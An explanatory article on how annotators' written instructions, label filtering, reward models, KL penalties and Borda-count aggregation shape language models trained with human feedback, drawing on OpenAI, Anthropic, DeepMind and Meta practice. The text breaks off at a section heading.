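# How annotators' instructions and values shape models trained on human preference data

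## How a written instruction becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes the model fluent and well informed, but it may still ramble when asked a question. The developer then pays people to compare answers, and adjusts the model until it writes more of the kind they choose. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it for its early assistants. Both companies published detailed accounts in 2022.

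Models are trained on human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2022 paper on Anthropic's system, Bai, Jones and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise.

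Annotators (also called labelers, raters or crowdworkers) compare model outputs under written instructions from the designers, the developer's staff who also decide how to use the annotators' choices. An instruction's effect on the finished model therefore depends on how annotators apply it and what designers do with the resulting choices.

In a hypothetical case, a user writes that they have felt exhausted for a month despite sleeping eight hours a night, and asks what might be wrong. The model produces two answers. Answer A goes through common causes (low iron, thyroid trouble, sleep apnoea, depression) and explains which blood tests would help to tell them apart. Answer B says in two sentences that tiredness can have many causes and that the user should see a doctor. The annotator's instruction is "choose the more helpful answer".

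### The instruction and the choice

Instructions to annotators are rarely a single line. When a developer buys comparisons from a data vendor, they agree on long documents full of corner cases and priorities, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers choose how much guidance to give, and two 2022 projects chose differently. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic told crowdworkers to pick the more helpful and honest answer, but let them decide what "helpful" meant.

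In the tired user's case, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "useful to this person tonight" will choose A, while one who takes it to mean "what a responsible adviser would do" may well choose B. The choice can also depend on which criterion comes first. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same careful person could pick A in training and B in evaluation.

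The annotator also has to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labelers did not write the prompts, so they may misread the user's intent. The tired user may have already seen two doctors, for example, and the annotator would have no way to know.

This process produces a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, with a label on the answer the annotator chose. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both can be wrong.

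Annotators often produce many pairs at once. In the OpenAI project, they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Some also wrote example answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on about 13,000 prompts with such answers before using any comparisons, so the instructions also influenced the model through what annotators wrote.

### Which labels survive

Designers seldom train on every annotator's choice unchanged. A filter is any step before training that removes or reweights annotators or their labels, or rewrites the labels. Some filters are so routine that they are easy to overlook as decisions. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred an answer, then discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a strong preference counted no more than a moderate one.

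Combining several people's choices can have a similar effect. Suppose ten annotators judge the tired-user pair, and seven choose A. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between designers passing on a yes-or-no verdict, such as the majority's choice, and passing on the share of annotators on each side. If they pass on only the majority's choice, the next stage receives A as the winner, with no record that three annotators disagreed.

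Designers can check labels against gold labels, which are answers they fixed in advance, or compare annotators with one another. The second method gives an agreement rate, which is how often two annotators choose the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues report a rate of 72.6% among the annotators who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

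These figures look higher than they are, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the three rates above become kappas of roughly 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26. Chance agreement can be much higher when annotators share a habit. If two annotators each choose the see-a-doctor answer in 90% of health questions, whatever the details, they would agree 82% of the time by habit alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only about 0.17.

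An average agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. A rate of 72.6% could mean that annotators split about 84 to 16 on every pair, or that they are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A designer would want to know which, because in the second case the instruction gives no usable guidance on more than half the data.

Coyne argues that whether high agreement is the right goal depends on what annotators are for. If their job is to extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, gold labels are a sensible test. If their job is to represent the views of a varied public, disagreement is part of what the designers set out to measure, and screening it out defeats the purpose. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that annotators read the instruction as the designers meant it, because they could all share the same misreading.

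### From labels to scores

A developer can't ask annotators about every answer a model might write, so it trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score.

To get from choices to scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. It says that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores and d for the gap r(A) − r(B). Then

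P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and, turned round,

d = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If 70% of annotators choose A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2.

Training finds this gap by repeatedly adjusting the reward model to lower its average penalty. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. With a gap of 0, the penalty is 0.69 for each of the ten choices. With a gap of 0.85, it is 0.36 for each of the seven votes for A and 1.20 for each of the three for B. The average is then 0.61, the lowest any gap can give. If the designers had kept only the majority choice, this pair would have no votes for B, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite. In practice, the rest of the data and a short training run limit the gap.

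Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Scores of 2.00 and 1.15 are equivalent to scores of 102.00 and 101.15, so a score on its own doesn't measure how good a response is. The difference of 0.85 also doesn't show why seven people chose A. They may have valued the information, simply liked the longer answer, or found B dismissive, and the dataset doesn't record their reasons.

The arithmetic also makes the method look better than it is, because few pairs get ten annotators. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the formula was originally used to match players in games, and that preference datasets contain only sparse comparisons among a limited number of answers. They call its use in reward modeling successful but say it is unclear why it should work there. A reward model's scores for answers to the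 tired user are therefore mostly extrapolated from other annotators' judgments of other pairs, about headaches, insomnia or tax returns.

Bai and colleagues found some evidence that the gap between two answers' scores matches how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the match was very close, so a gap of 0.85 corresponded to about a 70% preference. The match was slightly worse when the training data also covered harmlessness, and worse again among high-scoring answers. That last weakness matters because the next stage of training pushes towards high-scoring answers.

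### From scores to behaviour

The model that will talk to users is called the policy. In this stage it writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts (Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000), with no annotator reading the answers.

Left alone, the process tends to go wrong. The reward model is reliable only for text resembling what annotators compared, and a policy under pressure to score well can drift outside that range. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives examples of the results, such as repeated text, sudden switches of language and tidy-looking mathematics with wildly wrong answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

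objective = average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model and leaves less room to raise the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers differ in how much weight they give the penalty, and Bai and colleagues gave it so little that they thought it might be unnecessary.

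The choice of β has a consequence that is easy to miss. The policy that best satisfies this objective has a known form, which both Lambert and Rafailov and colleagues derive. For two answers it comes down to

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(d/β)

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A or B for the tired user. With β at 1, the new odds of A over B are 7 to 3, the same as the annotators' split. With β at 0.5, they are about 5.4 to 1. With β at 0.1, they are about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never writes B, even though nearly a third of the annotators preferred it and the instruction didn't rule it out. (Real training stops short of this ideal solution, so the actual shift will differ.) If the starting model had instead been nine times as likely to write B as A, then with β at 1 it would still write B about four times as often, even though most annotators preferred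 A.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, scores each response by its probability under the policy relative to its probability under the starting model. It fits these scores directly to the preference pairs, so it needs no separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the pull towards the starting model, so the points above about what a label can and cannot convey still apply.

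The tired user sees one answer and doesn't know there was ever a choice. By 2026, the training behind that answer is more complicated than the 2022 recipe. Lambert describes leading models that go through many rounds of training, some of which reward the model for passing automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers also use other AI models as annotators, and Lambert notes that outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems. A habit in a deployed model may therefore come from a stage with no human annotators.

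### Where the meaning can change

There are three places along this chain where what the designers meant can turn into something else.

Designers write "helpful" in the instructions, and the annotator decides what it means in a particular case. Instruction documents are therefore evidence of what designers asked for, but not of how annotators interpreted it. The best evidence of interpretation comes from controlled experiments that change the wording of the instructions or the annotators' training, then check whether their choices change. Formal theory helps determine what anyone could infer about an annotator's reasons from their choices alone.

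When three annotators choose B, a filter may still remove their labels before training. Researchers can study the effect of filtering by re-analysing the data with and without the filter, provided the developer saved the removed labels. Audits of published datasets are easier, but they cover only the labels that were retained.

Labels that favour one answer to a question about tiredness can lead a policy to write long lists of possible diagnoses for everyone, including people who need to go to hospital immediately. Audits that compare a reward model or a policy with the labels behind it give direct evidence of how labels affect behaviour, as do experiments that train models on altered labels. Developers' case reports can be very informative, because only the developer has the whole record, but developers choose which cases to publish. Observation of deployed systems gives the weakest evidence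 about causes, because different causes can produce the same answers. If a chatbot sends every tired user to a doctor, the reason could be a line in the instructions, the caution of a few annotators, a filter, a low β or a training stage that didn't involve annotators.

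## What annotators were told, in published and leaked instructions

In 2022, Anthropic's annotators had a page called "Advanced Instructions", parts of which Bai and colleagues reproduced. On it, the designers wrote that the AI should be especially humble about important or sensitive questions and should encourage the user to seek expert advice. An annotator who had read that page had a good reason to choose the answer that told the tired user to see a doctor, unlike one who had read only the short instruction to choose the more helpful and honest answer.

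### What "helpful" meant

Ouyang and colleagues published part of the guide that OpenAI gave its annotators for InstructGPT. The guide defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve their task. For example, a helpful answer is clear and doesn't ramble. It answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It doesn't assume that "football" means American football. If a request is too confusing, the model should ask for clarification and explain what is confusing about it.

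OpenAI defined "truthful" as accurate and not misleading. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise. OpenAI counted the reply "It's not totally clear" as a failure, even though it doesn't quite say that she went to jail.

To count as harmless, a response had to avoid causing physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage to property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. Bad real-world advice counted as harmful. Sexual or violent content counted as harmful only if the user hadn't asked for it.

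These definitions narrow the annotator's choice but still leave room for judgment. An annotator could decide that Answer A solves the tired user's task or that it goes on too long.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", explaining that they wanted to test training techniques, not to prescribe what the words mean. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking.

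They did this only "for the most part", though, with substantial exceptions. The short instruction for the helpfulness task linked to the Advanced Instructions, which do define helpfulness. There the designers asked annotators to judge whether the response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, either directly or by drawing out information that would be useful later. Someone describing a personal difficulty might need empathy, while someone with a practical question probably wants a concise answer. The AI should help as a friend or an expert would.

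The page also had worked examples. In one, a user with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. Anthropic's designers criticised one answer for asking the user to describe the pets, since the model doesn't need to know. They criticised another for recommending a website that probably doesn't exist, and a third for making up a statistic. In a fourth, the model claimed to have asked its son Cody. The answer they called great was correct and modest. It advised introducing the animals slowly, giving each its own safe space, and seeing a vet or trainer if there are serious problems.

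The two companies' instructions were more alike than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI ended a long guide by asking annotators to use their best judgement. Anthropic gave annotators a page of marked answers, although it said it relied on their intuitions.

Guidance that Anthropic wrote for a few dozen people in 2022 is now also used to instruct AI annotators. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model that labels pairs in place of people. The prompt repeats Anthropic's passage about a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt almost word for word, including the mention of a friend or expert.

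### Which aim comes first

A longer, more accurate answer can also be riskier, so annotators need to know which aim takes priority. OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but usually had them rank truthfulness and harmlessness above it in the final evaluations. The excerpts that Ouyang and colleagues printed come from those evaluations, so they are easy to mistake for the rule used in training.

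The evaluation rule had an exception. Annotators could favour the more helpful output if it met three conditions:

- it was much more helpful than the other;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task was not in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose an annotator thinks answer A is much more helpful to the tired user than answer B, but slightly riskier because the user might put off seeing a doctor. Under the published guide, the annotator should choose B, because the question is medical and the exception doesn't apply. Under the training rule, which put helpfulness first, the annotator should choose A. Anyone who used the published guide to explain InstructGPT's behaviour in a case like this would be applying the wrong rule, because the model's training data was labelled under the one that favours A.

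Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the reversal. They wrote that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them would involve difficult design decisions, which they left for later. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests. How much it should refuse depends on the application, and it might also refuse innocent requests.

Early in the project, OpenAI asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. It substituted narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

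Anthropic handled the conflict by collecting two datasets, with about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness data, annotators deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic titled the task "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things" and told annotators to choose the *more harmful* of the two answers at each turn. Anyone training a harmless model on these choices has to treat the answer the annotator rejected as the better one.

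Red-teamers chose the worse of two answers and the conversation continued from it, so red-team conversations tended to get worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues wanted annotators to be able to trick the model fully, which was useful for their other research. But they came to believe that this design made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to have annotators choose the better answer instead. When a red-teamer picks the worse answer, the other may also be bad, so the pair may contain no example of a good way to respond.

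The meaning of "harmful" wasn't fixed either. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular annotators suggestions for more advanced conversations. One was to ask the model for vital information and treat factual mistakes, or at least confident ones, as harmful. Another was to ask nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, in the hope that the model would learn to contradict the user. Red-teamers who had earlier looked for insults or help with a crime might now choose a confidently wrong answer as the more harmful one, and both kinds of choice would go into the data under the same label.

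### Guidance in the chat room, and who received it

Both companies supplemented their written instructions with ongoing conversation. Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent, and used their chat room to settle edge cases. Bai and colleagues talked to their regular annotators every day on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and discussed difficult cases as they came up. Researchers and annotators probably worked out much of what "helpful" meant in practice through these conversations. If an OpenAI annotator had asked about the tired user, the reply could have settled dozens of similar cases without any change to the written instructions.

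Ouyang and colleagues concluded from this that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions and answered the annotators' questions, so the annotators' choices partly reflected what the researchers wanted and, by extension, what OpenAI wanted. The annotators' own preferences also mattered, as did the fact that this was a paid job and the choice of customers who wrote the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI selected those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

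OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and they were not a representative sample of any public. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%.

Anthropic used workers in the United States from Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It chose about 30 regular annotators, mainly for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were. A larger group mostly did red-teaming. Early on, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. About two-thirds of the regular annotators who answered Anthropic's survey were white, as were more than four-fifths of the larger group.

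Pay can also influence how annotators work, as instructions do. Anthropic asked annotators to consider the responses carefully, but it paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task, which Bai and colleagues noted encouraged quicker conversations. It paid Upwork workers by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the regular annotators' comparisons in a given week.

### Asking several questions instead of one

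Another way to reduce ambiguity is to stop asking annotators for a single overall judgement. DeepMind did this for a chatbot called Sparrow by breaking down "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 rules, each short and understandable on its own (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). One rule was "Do not make statements which are threatening." Another barred Sparrow from offering financial advice but allowed it to answer general questions about investment.

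In one task, an annotator saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether Sparrow broke it. In a separate task, annotators picked the response they thought best. DeepMind trained one reward model on the rule judgements and others on the preferences.

Glaese and colleagues chose narrow rules because broad terms such as "toxicity" are ambiguous. They consulted a company lawyer on the rules about medical, legal and financial advice. If the medical rule worked like the financial one, an annotator looking at answer A would have to decide whether a list of possible causes and blood tests is medical advice or general information, rather than whether A was more helpful than B. People can still disagree about that narrower question. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that annotators didn't always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and that some requirements remained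 ambiguous. Where the rules didn't apply, annotators relied on their own idea of the best response.

Meta had annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately for Llama 2, a chat model it released in 2023. Annotators working on helpfulness judged how well an answer fulfilled the user's request, while those working on safety judged whether it broke Meta's safety guidelines. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could do well on helpfulness and badly on safety. Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

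The safety guidelines also described a good answer as one that first deals with any immediate danger, then explains the risks, and then gives further information if possible. Meta's list of risks included unqualified medical advice, so answer A might have scored well for helpfulness and poorly for safety.

Asking separate questions about these aims moves the trade-off between them from the annotators to the designers, who have to decide how much each score counts. Meta's designers decided this when they combined the two scores, whereas in OpenAI's evaluations the person reading the two answers made the trade-off case by case, with some guidance.

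A company can also train on labels collected under another company's instructions. Meta trained its safety reward model partly on Anthropic's red-team comparisons, for which Anthropic had told annotators to pick the worse answer.

### Whose judgement the annotator supplies

When the instructions don't cover a case, an annotator has to rely on something else, such as a guess at what the company wants, their own view, or their sense of what most people would think. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. He argues that what they should rely on depends on why the designers are asking them, and that designers rarely make this clear.

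An annotator may be *extending the designers' judgement*. The designers know what they want but can't look at every case, so the annotator tries to answer as they would. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with.

An annotator may provide evidence because they know something the designers don't. They may know a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Designers who ignored good evidence of either kind would be making a factual mistake.

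Or annotators may have *authority*, a right to a say in how the system behaves. Designers would then have a reason to follow the annotators' decisions even when they think those decisions are wrong. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has this authority, but he thinks a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to give its decisions weight. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

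Each role calls for different wording, different people and a different way of handling disagreement. The example questions below are Coyne's.

| Role | Wording that suits it | Whom to choose | What to pass on when annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | People who judge as the designers would | Usually a single verdict, since disagreement is noise |
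| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People with relevant expertise | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative group, or people who know the community well | The share on each side |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random, representative sample | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

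Annotators could take any of the three roles when judging answers to the tired user. An annotator extending OpenAI's judgement would ask how cautious OpenAI wants its model to be. A doctor providing evidence would ask which answer is medically sound. A sample of the public with authority could decide how far a chatbot should go before telling worried people to seek professional help. They might well choose different answers, and the instruction "choose the more helpful answer" doesn't specify which role they have.

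Some annotator roles conflict. If a company picks annotators because they agree with its designers, they aren't independent enough to have authority. Extending the designers' judgement also usually conflicts with giving evidence, because matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from finding the truth. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want to follow the facts or the community's view. He thinks annotators can both give evidence and have authority, as juries do. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how the jurors were chosen.

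Coyne's main criticism is that vague instructions mix the roles by accident. He quotes OpenAI's guide, in which the annotators' job is to ensure that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless. He argues that an annotator can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of the words or the community's. If annotators choose different readings, the reward model learns from a mix of them. He believes that many, if not most, published instructions have this problem, and that it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

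His example is weaker than it looks because the line comes from the guide for the final evaluations, not the training stage, and is followed by more than a page of definitions and examples. But the rest of that guide supports him in a different way. Annotators had to use evidence to work out what the user intended, and extend the designers' judgement by applying OpenAI's ranking of the three aims. In borderline cases, they had to rely on their own taste by asking which output *they* would rather receive from a customer assistant.

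Anthropic's project is mixed too. Coyne puts it mainly in the evidence category, because annotators could interpret the terms themselves and Anthropic didn't select annotators for agreement. He adds that the discussions of hard cases on Slack diluted the annotators' judgement with the designers' own. The Advanced Instructions make that criticism considerably stronger, because marking one sample answer "great" and another "terrible" teaches annotators to judge as the designers do.

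This matters for responsibility as well as for data quality. Coyne warns that a company could appear to defer to independent annotators while keeping most of the control, which would seem to shift some of the blame for a harmful answer to people who had little say. Anthropic printed its detailed instructions in an appendix, but a reader who saw only the words "as they see fit" would credit the annotators with choices that Anthropic had partly made.

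The idea that mixed roles cause disagreement is still a conjecture. Some pairs of answers may be so close that even annotators with the same role in mind would split on them. Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way annotators approach their work.

Coyne proposes using a separate process for each quality. Designers could set a model's tone themselves, experts could judge its factual accuracy, people who know a community's standards could judge what is offensive there, and a representative group could decide how the model should handle political controversies. DeepMind and Meta had already separated some of these questions, but Coyne would also change who answers each one. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide what happens when a medically accurate answer has the wrong tone. Coyne accepts that his proposal leaves this open, but points out that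 any single reward already contains such a decision, whether or not anyone made it deliberately.

### A survey that coaches its respondents

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a combination of survey research and content moderation. As in survey research, developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements. The result then determines which outputs a system will produce and which it will suppress, as in content moderation.

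Telling respondents in advance what a good answer is would ruin a survey, but content moderators are supposed to follow the platform's rules rather than their own taste. The worked examples about cats and dogs therefore look like malpractice if annotation is a survey, and like ordinary training if it is moderation. A developer that presents its model as reflecting human preferences is treating its data as survey responses, even though it may have collected the data by having annotators apply its rules.

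D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that current RLHF projects fall short as surveys in several respects. One is construct validity, which is whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. InstructGPT's reversed priorities illustrate this problem, since "better" meant one thing in training and another in evaluation. D'Alonzo and colleagues also find problems with how developers combine answers, interpret the results, and define the population that respondents are supposed to represent.

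If preference training is judged as content moderation, its rules are hard to inspect. Once training has turned thousands of choices into a model's behaviour, there may be no written rule that people can quote and dispute. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that value judgements are embedded deep inside these systems, which makes them difficult to scrutinise.

They also read OpenAI's public reports, system cards (the documents that accompany a new model) and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They concluded that developers don't disclose enough about RLHF for outsiders to assess how deployed systems serve people with different values. Judging by the 2022 papers, someone trying to explain one of InstructGPT's behaviors would want the instructions in force when annotators made the relevant choices, the answers annotators got in the chat room, and some idea of who they were. Ouyang and colleagues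 reported a good deal about who the annotators were, but the instructions they printed don't come from the stage when those choices were made.

A developer could reply that survey standards don't apply to it. Coyne argues that if annotators are only extending the designers' judgement, complaints that they are unrepresentative are misplaced, because nobody asked them to represent anyone. This defence is coherent, but a developer who used it would have to stop describing the result as what people prefer and accept full responsibility for it as what the company prefers. It also doesn't answer the objection about secrecy, since users of a moderated system have an obvious interest in knowing the rules.

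### Inside OpenAI's Project Lily

More recent information comes from leaks. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media on instruction guides, chat channels and a rating system that OpenAI uses with hundreds of contractors. The contractors work on real ChatGPT conversations.

For each task, the contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what they think the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of possible responses. According to one guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Cox also saw documents that showed contractors training ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic.

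Project Lily's instructions have similar aims to the 2022 instructions. InstructGPT's annotators also had to infer what the user meant, but Project Lily's contractors have to write their interpretation down before they rate anything. If two of them disagree about an answer for the tired user, OpenAI could check whether they understood the request differently or understood it the same way but wanted different things. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what the user has previously used ChatGPT for. If it showed that the tired user had already asked how to get a second opinion, "see a doctor" would be a much less helpful reply.

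The word "appropriately" in the style rule leaves contractors plenty of discretion. If a response to the tired user opens with a sentence of sympathy, one contractor could find it appropriately warm, and another could see it as the sort of flattery that OpenAI is trying to train out.

The context that helps contractors can also expose users' private information. Cox found that prompts could contain sensitive personal details, and that some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. OpenAI replied that it uses a model to remove personal information from conversations before contractors see them, but acknowledged that some details can get through. It also hides usernames, and a guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns.

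Cox reports that OpenAI uses this work to improve ChatGPT's responses, but that doesn't link the ratings to a particular released model. Ratings can improve a system by training a reward model, by helping staff choose between two versions, or by revealing a fault that engineers fix another way. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Neither the published nor the leaked instructions are likely to be a fair sample of everything annotators read. OpenAI decided which pages of its 2022 guide to print, and presumably chose ones it was happy to defend. Cox was reporting a story about privacy, and saw what people inside the project were able and willing to show.

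### Clear instructions, different choices

These documents show that OpenAI wanted its model to correct false premises and Anthropic didn't want its model to claim to have a son. It is much less clear how annotators used the instructions.

OpenAI asked its annotators whether the instructions had made their task clear. All 19 who responded agreed, 11 of them strongly. Yet annotators on the project chose the same answer only about 73% of the time. The survey was voluntary and covered about half the team, and many of the disagreements may have been over answers of similar quality. Even so, people who are confident that they understand an instruction can still apply it differently. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that more study was needed on how different instructions affect annotators' choices and, ultimately, the model.

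In its Advanced Instructions, Anthropic warned annotators that the model had no internet access and would often make up websites, and told them to treat any link with great suspicion. It also asked them to check specific claims and never to reward false ones. Bai and colleagues nevertheless reported that annotators often preferred responses containing links that didn't work. They added that they hadn't expected annotators to do much fact-checking, even though annotators had been told to do it.

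Some of those annotators may never have opened the longer page. Others may have read it and still found the links convincing, or noticed that a link was dead but thought the rest of the answer was better. In each case, the dataset would contain the same pair of answers, with the one that had the broken link marked as preferred.

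## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about annotators' reasons

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as how the annotator read the instruction, what they value, or whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The missing reasons for choosing an answer with a dead link are an example.

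A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to combine judgements that people made by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how it combines them, and the higher-scoring answer is not always the one most annotators chose.

### Sixty against forty

Suppose the tired user's question has three possible answers. As before, A lists causes and blood tests, and B says to see a doctor. C offers sympathy and suggests more rest. The instruction is still "choose the more helpful answer".

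Suppose 60% of annotators take "helpful" to mean informative, and rank response A first, B second and C third. The other 40% take it to mean responsible. They rank B first and C second, and put A last because they think it encourages people to diagnose themselves.

A therefore beats each rival by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. Most people would call A the winner, but the reward model puts B first. To see why, add up the share of annotators each answer wins against its two rivals:

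A = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

B = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4

C = 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4

This total is called the Borda count, after an old voting rule. Dividing it by the number of answers gives an average that ranks the answers in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count when there is hidden context.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages gives scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. Those scores imply that 42% of annotators would choose A over B, but 60% do. Training the policy on these scores can magnify the mistake. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B and β is 0.1, the ideal policy writes B about 21 times as often as A.

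Training settles when no change to any score would lower the average penalty. At that point, each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total. Suppose B had more actual wins than A but a score no higher than A's. The model would then predict that B does no better than A against C and wins at most half its contests with A. B's predicted total couldn't be larger than A's, which contradicts the actual totals. So B must have the higher score.

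The theorem assumes unlimited data, a fixed set of answers, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. No real dataset meets these conditions, so the Borda count is better thought of as what training tends towards than as an exact prediction.

### When the Borda count matters

Much hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators' lapses are random and affect every answer alike, the reward model will normally rank answers by their average value to annotators. Problems arise when annotators' standards favour particular answers, as the cautious reading favours B.

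Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley–Terry model fits only if each answer has a fixed strength and the odds between two answers are the ratio of their strengths. The odds of A beating C are then the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. In the example, A beats B by 1.5 to 1 and B always beats C, so A should always beat C too, yet it does so only 60% of the time. A designer with many labels on each of these pairs could spot the problem, but few pairs get that many.

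There is a case for B winning, since nobody puts it last, while 40% put A last. But the Borda count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, most of whose users come from richer families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This makes the chatbot slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the grant. They also note that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, because it would favour the people with the most extreme views.

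The result also depends on which answers are compared and how often. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. With C in the data, A still comes first as long as C appears less than half as often as each of the others. So an answer that nobody ranks first can determine which of the other two wins. Designers may not realise they are making this choice, because the mix of answers depends on which models wrote them.

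This sensitivity also appears in real survey data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated different groups' preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as a rival could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136.

Borda counts also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to rank B last, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so their favourite, A, would win. An organised group of users sending feedback to a chatbot might do this, though a contractor paid by the hour has little reason to.

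### The same annotators after a filter

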